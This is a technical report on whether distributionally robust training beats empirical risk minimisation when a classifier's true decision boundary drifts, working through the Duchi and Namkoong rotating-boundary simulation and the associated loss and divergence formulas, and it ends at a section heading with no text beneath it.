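# Robust training and empirical risk minimisation when the true decision boundary drifts

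## Background: two ways of fitting a model, and what drift does to them

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. In supervised machine learning, an algorithm finds the rule by fitting a model to past examples with known labels. The usual method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss on those examples. Robust training, also known as distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), picks the model with the lowest worst-case expected loss over a chosen set of distributions near that of the training data.

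Whichever method a lender uses, the link between an applicant's finances and the chance of default gradually changes after training, as interest rates move and employers close. Robust training prepares a model for data that differ from the training data in certain ways. Whether it protects against drift depends on how closely the drift resembles those differences.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

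Let x denote an applicant's inputs (income, debts, size of the loan) and y the label, which is +1 for a default and −1 for repayment. Each past loan is a draw from a probability distribution P over pairs (x, y), called the data-generating process. A model with parameters θ gives each applicant a score, and the sign of the score is the predicted label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs x whose score is zero.

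A loss ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how bad a prediction was. For a linear score xᵀθ, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y·xᵀθ). It is zero for a confident correct answer, between 0 and 1 for a less confident correct one, and above 1 for a wrong one, increasing with confidence. The error rate counts wrong answers regardless of confidence.

Given n past examples, ERM solves

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

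The average stands in for the expected loss under P, which nobody can compute because nobody knows P. If new loans also come from P, the fitted model should do well on them, and that is what "in-distribution performance" means. Robust training replaces the single distribution with a set 𝒬 and solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) call 𝒬 the ambiguity set and trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who orders stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so sets of Scarf's kind always include some implausible ones. Many later researchers have instead used a ball, which contains every distribution within a certain radius of the training data and makes robust training the same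 as ERM when the radius is zero.

An f-divergence ball contains the distributions that reweighting the past loans can produce, with the radius limiting how far the weights may stray from equal. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews a result that, for a small radius and a smooth divergence, the worst-case loss is roughly the average loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses. The worst-case weights are high for loans with above-average loss and low for those with below-average loss, so the worst-case loss penalises uneven performance.

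A Wasserstein ball lets examples move, with longer moves using up more of its radius, so it can include distributions with applicants unlike any in the records. Often only the inputs may move, and the labels stay fixed. For a linear classifier with hinge loss, robust training then amounts to ERM plus a penalty equal to the radius times the size (norm) of θ. Practitioners have long added such penalties to prevent overfitting rather than to handle drift.

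Where the training data come in known groups, the ambiguity set can consist of all mixtures of those groups, and the worst mixture is the worst group on its own. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) on photographs of celebrities, with hair colour as the label. The smallest group, blond men, made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. With standard settings, robust training and ERM both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group, because the networks had fitted the training images almost perfectly and left no high losses for robust training to act on. With early stopping, the robust model reached 88.3% on the worst group, against 25.0% for ERM, while its average accuracy was 91.8%, against 94.6% for ERM. Robust training gained much more accuracy on the worst group than it lost on average, but the case was favourable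 because the researchers knew the groups beforehand and tested on one of them.

The radius can shrink as data accumulate if its purpose is to protect against the error from a small sample, but it has to stay fixed if it is meant to protect against later changes in the data distribution. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) keep it fixed for this second purpose in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Collecting more records from last year doesn't reduce the difference between last year and next year.

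### Concept drift, covariate shift and label shift

The probability of a pair factors as P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), where P(x) is how often a kind of applicant turns up and P(y | x) is how often that kind defaults. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu et al., 2020) uses "concept drift" for a change in either factor or both, but notes that other writers keep the term for a change in P(y | x). The rest of this report uses the narrow sense, because the true decision boundary moves only when P(y | x) changes.

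Take a loan classifier fitted in 2020.

- Covariate shift: more self-employed people apply in 2022, but an applicant with any given profile is as likely to default as before. P(x) has changed and P(y | x) has not. The old boundary is still correct, though the model's error rate may rise if it fitted self-employed applicants badly to begin with.
- Concept drift: the mix of applicants stays the same, but higher interest rates mean that a level of debt which used to be safe now often ends in default. P(y | x) has changed, and applicants near the old boundary belong on the other side of it.
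- Label shift: the overall default rate rises, while defaulters as a group look just as they did and so do repayers. P(y) has changed and P(x | y) has not.

Label shift also changes P(y | x), so it is less separate from concept drift than the list suggests. Suppose the default rate goes from 10% to 20%. The odds of default rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and Bayes' rule multiplies every applicant's odds by that factor. A profile that carried a 20% risk now carries 36%. Because one number describes the whole change, a lender who knows the new default rate can correct for it. Concept drift in general has no such simple correction. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, also warn that their categories of drift overlap. They add that a change in P(x) can be detected without labels, whereas detecting a change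 in P(y | x) typically requires them. For a loan, the label may come years after the decision.

### Gradual change and stale models

In the terminology of Cerqueira and colleagues, drift is "gradual" when two concepts coexist for a while, with more and more examples coming from the new one. Continuous change in a single concept, such as a slowly rotating boundary, is "incremental" drift. However, *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that some researchers treat incremental drift as a variant of gradual drift. Here, "gradual" has that wider, everyday meaning of change in small steps, with no single date on which the old rule stopped applying.

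A fixed model becomes outdated because its boundary stays where training left it while the true boundary moves. Applicants who fall between the two get the wrong prediction, and the gap widens with time, though too little in any one month to cause alarm. *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for studying shifts in data, warns that this slow obsolescence can go unnoticed until somebody reviews the model. It also warns against the common practice of splitting records at random for testing, which puts old and recent examples in both the training and test sets and can make a model look more durable than it is.

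Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how models go stale. They took 32 datasets from hospitals, airlines, finance and weather, chosen to contain no abrupt changes, and fitted four standard types of model that predict a number. Quality fell as the models aged in 91% of the 128 combinations. Some declined steadily, and others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed quickly. For example, on one dataset a neural network was accurate for a year before it began to degrade, while a penalised linear regression stayed accurate throughout. Both were fitted to the same data, so the choice of model clearly affects how well it ages. The study didn't test whether the choice between ERM and robust training also matters.

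For loans, Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared a default model frozen on loans from before 2010 with one refitted every year on the three preceding years. They measured AUC, the chance that a random defaulter gets a higher risk score than a random repayer (0.5 is guessing). Over 2010–2018, the frozen model averaged 0.608 and the refitted one 0.661. Concept drift may not explain the whole gap, because the applicants changed as well as the rule, and the two models learned from different sets of loans.

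### Mean loss, 90th-percentile loss and CVaR

How much a model suffers from drift depends on what one measures. Suppose model A has these hinge losses on ten loans:

0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1.5, 3.0

The mean loss is 6.0 / 10 = 0.6. The 90th-percentile loss is the smallest value that at least 90% of the losses do not exceed, here the ninth in order, 1.5. CVaR at level α (short for conditional value-at-risk, a term from finance) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of examples. At α = 0.2 that means the worst two loans, so CVaR is (1.5 + 3.0) / 2 = 2.25. The general formula is

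$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, \ell - \eta)\big]\right\},$$

where η acts as a threshold and only the excess above it counts. With η = 1.5, the average excess over the ten loans is 0.15, and 1.5 + 0.15 / 0.2 gives 2.25 again.

A percentile does not depend on how large the losses above it are. If the largest loss doubled to 6.0, the 90th-percentile loss would still be 1.5, while CVaR would rise to 3.75.

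By comparison, model B's scores are all close to zero. Its loss is 0.8 on seven of the loans and 1.2 on the other three.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 90th-percentile loss | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| CVaR at level 0.2 | 2.25 | 1.2 |
| Error rate | 20% | 30% |

B has the lower tail loss but makes more mistakes. Its scores are all small, which keeps the hinge loss close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. Anyone who reads "lower tail loss" as "fewer bad decisions" would choose the wrong model here. The same misreading is possible under drift, where a model with modest scores loses less on each new mistake but does not necessarily make fewer of them.

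Duchi and Namkoong describe CVaR as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation that makes up a share α of the data. In the example, this puts half the weight on each of A's two worst loans. Minimising CVaR is therefore a form of robust training, with an ambiguity set that caps every weight at 1/α times its original value. Duchi and Namkoong also show that f-divergence balls in general have a similar interpretation, so protecting against reweighting is the same as performing well on the tail of today's losses.

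### Two opposed senses of "robust"

Statisticians used the word "robust" long before machine learning did, and for nearly the opposite practice. Kuhn and colleagues credit the term "distributional robustness" to Peter Huber, a statistician concerned with outliers, which are stray data points that can badly distort an estimate.

Blanchet and colleagues distinguish robust training from classical robust statistics by when the problem with the data arises. In robust training, the available data are sound, but the model is used in a different environment after the decision is made. The sensible response is pessimism, expressed as a minimum over models of a maximum over distributions. In classical robust statistics, errors entered the records before the decision, and the model will be used on the clean distribution. The statistician can therefore be optimistic and look for the most favourable plausible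 correction of the data, which gives a minimum over models of a *minimum* over distributions.

Suppose five borrowers repay 2, 3, 3, 4 and 28 days late, and a lender wants one number to predict lateness, with squared error as the loss. ERM gives the mean, 8. A robust statistician would suspect the 28 and might report the median, 3, which the 28 hardly affects. Blanchet and colleagues cite the median as the solution of a min-min problem with suitably chosen weights. Robust training with the widest possible ambiguity set, which allows any weights on the five cases, gives 15, halfway between the extremes, so the 28 largely determines the answer.

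We can't tell from the record alone which treatment is right. The record may contain a clerk's typing error, or it may be an early example of a kind of borrower who will be common next year. Robust training raises its weight in both cases, which does harm if the label is wrong.

### What the comparison has to settle

There is reason to expect robust training to help with concept drift. An f-divergence ball contains reweightings of the pairs (x, y), which can change P(y | x) as well as P(x), so it includes some distributions in which the decision boundary has moved. For example, if one in ten applicants with a certain profile defaulted, giving the defaulters more weight and the repayers less can turn a safe profile into a risky one.

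The argument against robust training is that drift need not produce the worst distribution in the ball. It may even move the distribution outside the ball, since no reweighting can produce a default among applicants who all repaid. If the new distribution stays inside, the worst-case loss is an upper limit on the model's loss, but another model may still have a lower loss. Duchi and Namkoong state that for shifts other than the worst case, their formulation does not by itself guarantee better performance than ERM. Sagawa and colleagues add that a broad ambiguity set can produce overly pessimistic models, fitted to distributions that will never occur.

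Theory therefore doesn't settle which model does better under drift, and three questions have to be answered from cases. As the true boundary moves further from its position in training, does the robust model overtake the ERM model, and if so, how far must the boundary move first? Is the robust model then better on mean loss, tail loss and error rate, or only on some of them? How much performance on today's data does it give up?

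## A simulated classifier whose true boundary rotates

Researchers can rarely tell from real records how far a decision boundary has moved, so it is useful to start with a simulation in which they move it themselves. Duchi and Namkoong simulated inputs with five features, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The true boundary is a flat surface through the origin, perpendicular to a randomly chosen unit vector θ₀. Inputs on the side that θ₀ points to get the label +1, and inputs on the other side get −1. The simulation then flips each label with probability 0.1, so even a perfect model gets 10% of the examples wrong.

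Duchi and Namkoong used the hinge loss to fit four linear classifiers to 100 of these examples, one by ERM and three by robust training over an f-divergence ball of radius 0.5. The three robust models use different values of k (1.5, 2 and 4), which sets the shape of the ball. A smaller k lets single examples take larger weights, and Duchi and Namkoong treat it as the more robust choice.

To make the boundary drift, they picked a second random vector v of length one, at right angles to θ₀, and turned the true vector towards it:

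$$\theta_s = \theta_0 \cos s + v \sin s, \qquad 0 \le s \le \pi.$$

At s = 0 the true rule is unchanged, at 90° it is unrelated to the old one, and at 180° the true vector is −θ₀, which reverses every correct label. The mean and 90th percentile of each model's hinge loss were recorded on 100,000 test examples drawn at each angle, with 10% of labels flipped as before.

The inputs are spread evenly in all directions, so the old and new boundaries disagree on a share s/π of them, which is one in six at 30° and half at 90°. The distribution of inputs never changes, and half the labels are +1 at every angle, so the simulation is a clean case of concept drift. Monitoring only the inputs, or only the share of positive labels, would not detect the drift.

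### ERM wins at first and loses later

With no rotation, ERM had the lowest mean loss. At large angles the order reversed, and the most robust model (k = 1.5) did best. Duchi and Namkoong had predicted this reversal, along with lower 90th-percentile losses for smaller k, and they report that the plot matches their predictions. They also say that the pattern holds when they vary the share of flipped labels.

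They give the results as curves, without a table, and don't state in the text the angle at which the curves cross or the size of the gaps. This limits the result's usefulness, because a crossing at 20° would be a strong argument for robust training, while one at 80° would matter only to someone who planned to keep a nearly useless model. The data are easy to recreate, though. *DRO* (2025), a paper on an open-source Python library for robust training, lists a generator based on this simulation among the library's functions.

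Duchi and Namkoong fitted each model once and never updated it, so the angle stands in for time. If the true boundary turned by one degree a month, the results at 30° would describe a model two and a half years old. A fixed model's loss depends only on the boundary's final position, so it is the same whether the boundary turned gradually or all at once. The speed of drift would have mattered if they had refitted the models along the way.

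### How k and the radius limit the weights

Let qᵢ be the relative weight of training example i. A weight of 1 leaves the example as it was, a weight of 2 counts it twice, and the weights must average 1. The Cressie–Read family of divergences measures how far the weights stray from equality by averaging the function

$$f_k(q) = \frac{q^k - kq + k - 1}{k(k-1)}$$

over the examples. It is zero at q = 1 and grows in both directions. The ambiguity set contains every choice of weights whose average f_k is at most the radius ρ. Since the weights average 1, most of the formula drops out, and *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) writes the condition in its simpler form:

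$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^k \;\le\; 1 + k(k-1)\rho.$$

For k = 2, this means the variance of the weights is at most 2ρ. The simulation uses a radius of ρ = 0.5, so the variance can be as large as 1.

A larger ρ loosens the limit for all weights, while k controls how strongly the limit penalises very large ones. A weight of 10 contributes about 32 to the sum when k = 1.5 but 10,000 when k = 4. With 100 examples and a radius of 0.5, a single example can have at most about 15 times its original weight for k = 1.5, 11 times for k = 2 and 5 times for k = 4. One odd training example can therefore make up 15% of the worst-case distribution when k = 1.5, but only 5% when k = 4.

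Duchi and Namkoong describe the ball as shrinking when k grows. That is right for large weights on rare examples, but the three balls in the simulation are not nested. Suppose we discard half of the data and double the weight of the rest. The divergence is exactly 0.5 for k = 2, just inside the ball, but 0.55 for k = 1.5 and 0.58 for k = 4, so these weights are outside the other two balls. "More robust" here therefore means only more protection against rare, badly served examples.

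### From a search over weights to a search over one threshold

Robust training scores a candidate model by its worst-case loss, which is a maximum over n weights. A dual formula replaces this maximum with a minimum over a single number η, which acts as a threshold.

Pick any η. Because the weights average 1, the reweighted mean loss equals η plus the reweighted mean of (loss − η). Replacing the negative differences with zero can only increase the result. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, then limits the reweighted mean excess to the product of two factors. One depends on the weights alone, and the ball keeps it below c_k(ρ) = (1 + k(k−1)ρ)^{1/k}. The other depends on the losses alone. Every η therefore gives an upper limit on the worst-case loss, and Duchi and Namkoong prove that the lowest of these limits equals the worst-case loss:

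$$\mathcal{R}_k(\theta) = \inf_{\eta}\left\{ c_k(\rho)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - \eta)_+^{k_*}\big]\Big)^{1/k_*} + \eta \right\}, \qquad k_* = \frac{k}{k-1}.$$

Here (ℓ − η)₊ is the excess of the loss over the threshold, or zero if there is none. With k* = 1, and 1/α in place of c_k(ρ), this becomes the formula for CVaR. In the simulation k* is 3, 2 and 4/3 for the three values of k. The most robust model therefore cubes the excess losses before averaging them, so the largest ones dominate the average.

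The worst-case weights are zero for examples with losses below the best threshold. For the others, the weights are proportional to the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold, raised to the power 1/(k−1). That is the square of the excess for k = 1.5, the excess itself for k = 2 and its cube root for k = 4.

### Five losses worked through

Suppose a model has losses of 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 3.5 on five examples. The mean is 1 and the variance is 1.7. Take k = 2 and a small radius, ρ = 0.05, so that the variance of the weights can be at most 0.1. For k = 2 and a small radius, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, give the weights in closed form, as a straight-line function of the loss:

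$$q_i = 1 + \sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{\text{variance}}}\,(\ell_i - \text{mean}) = 1 + 0.243\,(\ell_i - 1).$$

This gives weights of about 0.76, 0.76, 0.88, 1.00 and 1.61. The reweighted mean is 1 + √(0.1 × 1.7), or about 1.41. The dual formula gives the same value. Its best threshold is η = −3.123, the root mean square excess over that threshold is 4.324, and c₂(0.05) = √1.1 ≈ 1.0488, so the worst-case loss is 1.0488 × 4.324 − 3.123 ≈ 1.41. Because losses can't be negative, a threshold below zero means that every example keeps some weight.

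The simulation used a radius ten times as large. Applied to the same five losses, its three settings give the following.

| k | ρ | Weights on losses 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 3.5 | Worst-case mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.76, 0.76, 0.88, 1.00, 1.61 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0, 0, 1.20, 1.51, 2.30 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.23, 0.23, 0.62, 1.00, 2.92 | 2.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.51, 0.79, 3.11 | 2.39 |

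At k = 4, the two zero-loss examples get no weight, and the weight spreads over the other three. At k = 1.5, most of the weight goes to the example with the largest loss. Increasing the radius ρ past a certain point has no effect. For k = 2, once ρ reaches 2, all the weight is on the example with a loss of 3.5, so the worst-case mean equals the largest loss.

As long as no weight falls to zero, the worst-case mean for k = 2 is exactly the mean plus √(2ρ) standard deviations. In *Variance-based Regularization with Convex Objectives*, Namkoong and Duchi use this link to discourage variable losses while keeping the optimisation problem convex, so an algorithm cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum.

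### Training the model

The worst-case weights depend on the losses, and the losses depend on the model. Training therefore alternates between the two:

1. Compute the loss of the current model on every training example.
2. Find the worst-case weights for those losses. Duchi and Namkoong do this by bisection, which closes in on the answer by repeatedly halving an interval.
3. Hold the weights fixed and change θ by a gradient step, in the direction that reduces the weighted loss fastest.
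4. Go back to the first step, and stop when the worst-case loss no longer falls.

The third step can hold the weights fixed even though they will change as soon as the model does. The weights already maximise the loss, so a tiny adjustment to them has no first-order effect on the worst-case loss. The gradient of the worst-case loss is therefore the weighted sum of the gradients for single examples.

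Duchi and Namkoong used this procedure for datasets of roughly 1,000 to 100,000 examples, such as the images of digits later in their paper. For small datasets, they minimised the dual formula directly over θ and η together, with a general-purpose solver. Both methods reach the same minimum worst-case loss because the hinge loss is convex in θ. For large neural networks, *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) describes an add-on to the PyTorch library that computes the weights within each small batch of examples and requires three extra lines in an ordinary training program.

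In the rotating simulation, about ten of the 100 training labels are wrong. Once a model has roughly found the boundary, these examples tend to have the highest losses, particularly if they are far from it, and robust training gives them the most weight. The method in *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) instead reduces the weight of high-loss examples, in the spirit of classical robust statistics. This is sensible for today's data, since the flipped labels are errors. But they are also the only training examples that agree with the fully reversed rule, and this determines how much drift the guarantee covers.

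### What the guarantee covers

Robust training guarantees an upper limit on the expected loss for every distribution in the ball, and the robust model has the lowest such limit of any model in its class. This guarantee covers a rotated boundary only if the rotated distribution is in the ball.

Without label noise, no radius is large enough for the uncertainty set to include the distribution after the boundary rotates. Every input on the positive side of the old boundary has the label +1 in training and the label −1 after a half turn. Reweighting the training data can't create these new pairs of input and label, so the divergence is infinite. The same is true of a rotation by a single degree, because the inputs between the old and new boundaries have labels they never had in training.

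Label noise changes this, because each input now appears with both labels, one nine times as often as the other. To imitate a half turn, reweighting must multiply the weight of the rare 10% of examples by 9 and divide that of the common 90% by 9. For k = 2, the mean squared weight is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1/81 ≈ 8.11, so the divergence is (8.11 − 1)/2 ≈ 3.56, about seven times the simulation's radius of 0.5. A rotation by a smaller angle s changes the labels for only a share s/π of the inputs, so its divergence is that share of 3.56 and reaches the radius at about 25°. The same calculation gives 39° for k = 1.5 and only 1.6° for k = 4, where the weight of 9 is raised to the fourth power.

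The guarantee can't explain why the robust models perform better at large angles. The model with k = 1.5 has no guarantee beyond 39°, yet it did best when the boundary had rotated a long way. Its advantage there comes from some property of the fitted model, not from the ball containing the drift.

The amount of drift the ball covers also depends awkwardly on label noise. If the simulation flipped 1% of the labels, a half turn would have a divergence of 48.5 for k = 2, and the ball would cover less than two degrees. If it flipped 30%, the divergence would be 0.38, and the ball would cover every rotation up to a half turn. An analyst who cleaned the labels would therefore get a guarantee against less drift, although the true boundary would be no more likely to move.

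Even inside the ball, the limit on the error rate can be far above the actual error rate. The perfect classifier for the original boundary has an error rate of 10%. The worst distribution in the ball for k = 2 raises this to 40% by putting extra weight on exactly the examples the classifier gets wrong. A rotation of 25°, at the edge of the same ball, raises it to only 21%, because the way the boundary moves is unrelated to the classifier's mistakes.

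Hu and colleagues prove that if we measure loss by the error rate, models rank in the same order in the worst case as they do on average, until the worst case reaches 100%. With k = 2 and ρ = 0.5, an error rate of 10% becomes 40% in the worst case, 20% becomes 60%, and 50% becomes 100%. Duchi and Namkoong's reversal concerns hinge losses, so we can't infer from it that the robust models also made fewer mistakes after the rotation.

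Hu and colleagues also compared the methods on eight classification datasets, using linear models and a ball of radius 0.5 based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the limit of the Cressie–Read family as k approaches 1. On unshifted test data, ERM had the lower error rate on all eight. They then reweighted the classes in the way that hurt each model most. ERM still had fewer errors on five datasets and robust training on two, with one tie. They attribute this to weighting each example separately, which lets the worst-case weights concentrate on individual misclassified examples. When they allowed only one weight per class, robust training beat ERM under the class reweighting on seven of the eight datasets, though this test favoured it because it had been trained for that kind of shift. It usually had more errors than ERM on the unshifted data.

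For concept drift, a comparable restriction would fix the distribution of inputs and let only the labels' dependence on them change. The library in *DRO* includes an ambiguity set of this kind, based on CVaR. This set would exclude some irrelevant distributions, but it still contains only reweightings, so it can't create a label that never occurred with a given input.

The ball discussed so far is centred on the distribution that generated the data, but the training algorithm has only 100 examples from that distribution, so a fitted model's worst-case loss is somewhat higher than the best possible. Duchi and Namkoong show that, for bounded losses, this gap shrinks roughly with the square root of n for k = 2 and k = 4, but only with the cube root for k = 1.5. Halving the gap takes about four times as many examples for k = 2 and k = 4 and eight times as many for k = 1.5, so the setting that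 tolerates the most rotation, k = 1.5, is also the hardest to estimate from a small sample. They also prove that no other method can improve on these rates in general. Hinge losses on normally distributed inputs have no upper bound, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the simulation.

An analyst who knew how much drift to expect could calculate the radius needed. Covering a rotation of 60° at k = 2, with 10% of labels flipped, requires a radius of 3.56/3, or about 1.2. But nobody knows the angle in advance, and Duchi and Namkoong call the lack of guidance on choosing the ambiguity set the most important limitation of their approach. One of their rules of thumb is to divide the training data into groups by outcome, hold out part of each group, and pick the k and ρ that give the lowest loss on the worst group. This uses variation within the existing data as a stand-in for future change,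 but the data contain no such variation if the boundary hasn't yet begun to rotate.

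## The rotating boundary worked out exactly

With unlimited training data, the rotating simulation can be solved by hand. Duchi and Namkoong don't give this calculation, but it suggests that the robust models' advantage at large angles comes from their smaller weights. Two classifiers with the same decision boundary make the same mistakes, but the one with smaller weights has a lower hinge loss on each mistake.

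### Reducing the classifier to one number

The training labels depend on an input x only through Z, its component along θ₀. Suppose a fitted vector θ also had a component at right angles to θ₀. Reversing that component would leave the expected loss unchanged, because the inputs are spread evenly in all directions. The hinge loss is convex, so the vector halfway between θ and its reversed version has an expected loss no higher than theirs, and that vector lies along θ₀. The same argument applies to the worst-case loss. With unlimited data, both ERM and robust training therefore return rθ₀ for some number r. As long as r is positive, it has no effect on the boundary and only sets how fast the scores grow with distance from it.

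After a rotation by s, the new rule uses the sign of Z cos s + V sin s, where V is another standard normal variable, independent of Z. For a given Z, the new rule disagrees with the old one with probability Φ(−|Z| cot s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The simulation then flips 10% of labels, so the chance that a label disagrees with the sign of Z is

$$q = 0.1 + 0.8\,\Phi(-|Z|\cot s).$$

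The loss is max(0, 1 − r|Z|) when the label agrees with the classifier and 1 + r|Z| when it doesn't. The mean loss is therefore

$$L(r, s) = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-q)\,(1 - r|Z|)_+ + q\,(1 + r|Z|)\big].$$

The average of q is the error rate, 0.1 + 0.8·s/π, which does not involve r.

ERM picks the r that minimises L at s = 0, where q is 0.1 everywhere. Raising r slightly reduces the loss on correct answers that lie within 1/r of the boundary, and increases the loss on all wrong answers. At the best r the two effects cancel:

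$$0.9\,\big(1 - e^{-1/(2r^2)}\big) = 0.1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln(9/8)}} \approx 2.06.$$

### The same boundary with smaller weights

The table compares the ERM classifier with one that has the same boundary and about half the weights.

| Rotation | Error rate of both | Mean loss, r = 2.06 (ERM) | Mean loss, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10.0% | 0.435 | 0.512 |
| 30° | 23.3% | 0.597 | 0.597 |
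| 60° | 36.7% | 0.960 | 0.811 |
| 90° | 50.0% | 1.417 | 1.083 |
| 180° | 90.0% | 2.399 | 1.655 |

The ERM classifier has the lower mean loss until the boundary has rotated by 30°, where the two are equal, and the classifier with smaller weights does better after that. Duchi and Namkoong found the same reversal, but here the two classifiers give the same label to every input. Large weights reduce the loss on correct answers near the boundary and increase the loss on wrong answers, especially those far from it. Overall, they lower the mean loss while 90% of the answers are right, but raise it once a quarter or more are wrong.

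A model with all its weights at zero gives every input a score of zero and has a hinge loss of exactly 1 at every angle. The ERM classifier's mean loss passes 1 at about 63°, and the smaller-weight classifier's at about 81°. At 90°, the zero-weight model therefore has a lower mean loss than either, even though it makes no predictions. So a low mean hinge loss after heavy drift is weak evidence that a model is useful.

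Robust training over a Wasserstein ball in which only the inputs move penalises the length of θ, and it can produce exactly the classifier with r = 1. In the simulation, r = 1 is the best choice at a radius of 0.20, and the zero vector is the best choice at a radius of 0.64 or more. *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) derives a similar penalty for the logistic loss, based on how far the weights are from a set of reference vectors.

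Unlike a reweighting ball, a Wasserstein ball can contain a distribution with a rotated boundary even without label noise. Rotating every input by the angle s and keeping its label transforms the old distribution into the new one. The average distance moved is 2.51·sin(s/2), so a radius of 0.20 covers at least 9°. It can't cover more than about 18°, because the rotation shifts the average of y·x by 1.28·sin(s/2), and no distribution in the ball can shift that average by more than the radius. The advantage over ERM begins at 30°, well outside the guarantee, as it did for the model with k = 1.5.

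An analyst could also get the same classifier with much less computation by training with ERM and then multiplying all the weights by 0.49. If the goal is lower hinge loss under drift, robust training should at least beat this rescaling to be worth using.

### Tail losses of the two classifiers

Tail measures favour small weights even more strongly, and they do so before any drift.

| Rotation | Measure | r = 2.06 (ERM) | r = 1 |
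|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 90th-percentile loss | 1 | 1 |
| 0° | CVaR at level 0.1 | 2.64 | 1.80 |
| 90° | 90th-percentile loss | 3.64 | 2.28 |
| 90° | CVaR at level 0.1 | 4.62 | 2.75 |

At 0°, exactly 10% of the answers are wrong. Every wrong answer has a loss above 1 and every other answer has a loss of at most 1, so the 90th percentile of the loss is 1 whatever the weights. CVaR at level 0.1 is then the average loss on the wrong answers, 1 + r·E|Z|, which increases with r. At 90°, half of the answers are wrong, so the 90th percentile is the loss on a wrong answer and also depends on r.

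A lower tail loss therefore doesn't show that a model serves its worst-served examples better. Both classifiers fail the same examples.

### CVaR training returns the ERM classifier or nothing

It would be natural to expect CVaR training to choose moderately smaller weights. With the hinge loss it doesn't. For a threshold η between 0 and 1 in the CVaR formula, the excess of the hinge loss over η is

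$$(1 - \eta - y\,x^\top\theta)_+ = (1-\eta)\left(1 - y\,x^\top\frac{\theta}{1-\eta}\right)_+ .$$

This is (1 − η) times the hinge loss of a rescaled model. The lowest possible average excess is therefore (1 − η) × 0.435, and the quantity to minimise becomes

$$\eta + (1-\eta)\,\frac{0.435}{\alpha}.$$

The expression is linear in η, so its minimum over 0 ≤ η ≤ 1 is at an endpoint. It equals 0.435/α at η = 0, where the best model is the ERM classifier, and 1 at η = 1, where the best model is the zero vector. Thresholds outside this range do no better, so the lowest achievable CVaR is min(1, 0.435/α). For α = 0.5 this is 0.87, achieved by the ERM classifier, and for α = 0.2 it is 1, achieved by the zero vector.

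The argument does not require normally distributed inputs. For any dataset and any linear model trained with the hinge loss and no penalty on the weights, CVaR training returns the ERM solution if the lowest mean training loss is below α, and the zero vector if it is above. Intermediate weights are optimal only when that loss equals α.

### The large-sample limits of the three robust models

For the f-divergence balls in the simulation, we can check whether a step of length r from the zero vector along θ₀ reduces the worst-case loss. When r is small, the loss on almost every example is 1 − rYZ, where Y is the label, so the worst-case mean loss is about 1 plus r times the worst-case mean of −YZ. If the worst-case mean of −YZ is positive, the step increases the loss. Because the worst-case loss is convex, the zero vector is then the best model overall.

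On the training distribution, −YZ has a mean of −0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.77. For k = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the formula "mean plus √(2ρ) standard deviations" would give +0.13, but it requires negative weights on the examples that the classifier gets most clearly right. The dual formula rules these out. Its best threshold is about η = −1.1, where the root mean square excess is 0.835, and the worst-case mean is √2 × 0.835 − 1.1 ≈ +0.08. This is still positive. The same calculation for the other settings gives:

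| Training method | Worst-case mean of −YZ | r with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | −0.64 | 2.06 |
| Robust, k = 4 | −0.03 | 1.37 |
| Robust, k = 2 | +0.08 | 0 |
| Robust, k = 1.5 | +0.12 | 0 |

With unlimited data, two of the three robust models in the simulation would therefore predict nothing. The third, with k = 4, is a usable classifier with the same boundary as ERM and weights a third smaller. Its mean loss is 0.460 without rotation, becomes lower than ERM's at about 20°, and reaches 1.186 at 90°. At large angles the models rank in the same order that Duchi and Namkoong saw, since smaller values of k give smaller weights.

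The zero vector is optimal at this radius because so much of the weight can fall on wrongly labelled inputs far from the boundary. A linear model can reduce its losses on these inputs without moving its boundary only by shrinking all its scores towards zero.

### What changes with only 100 training examples

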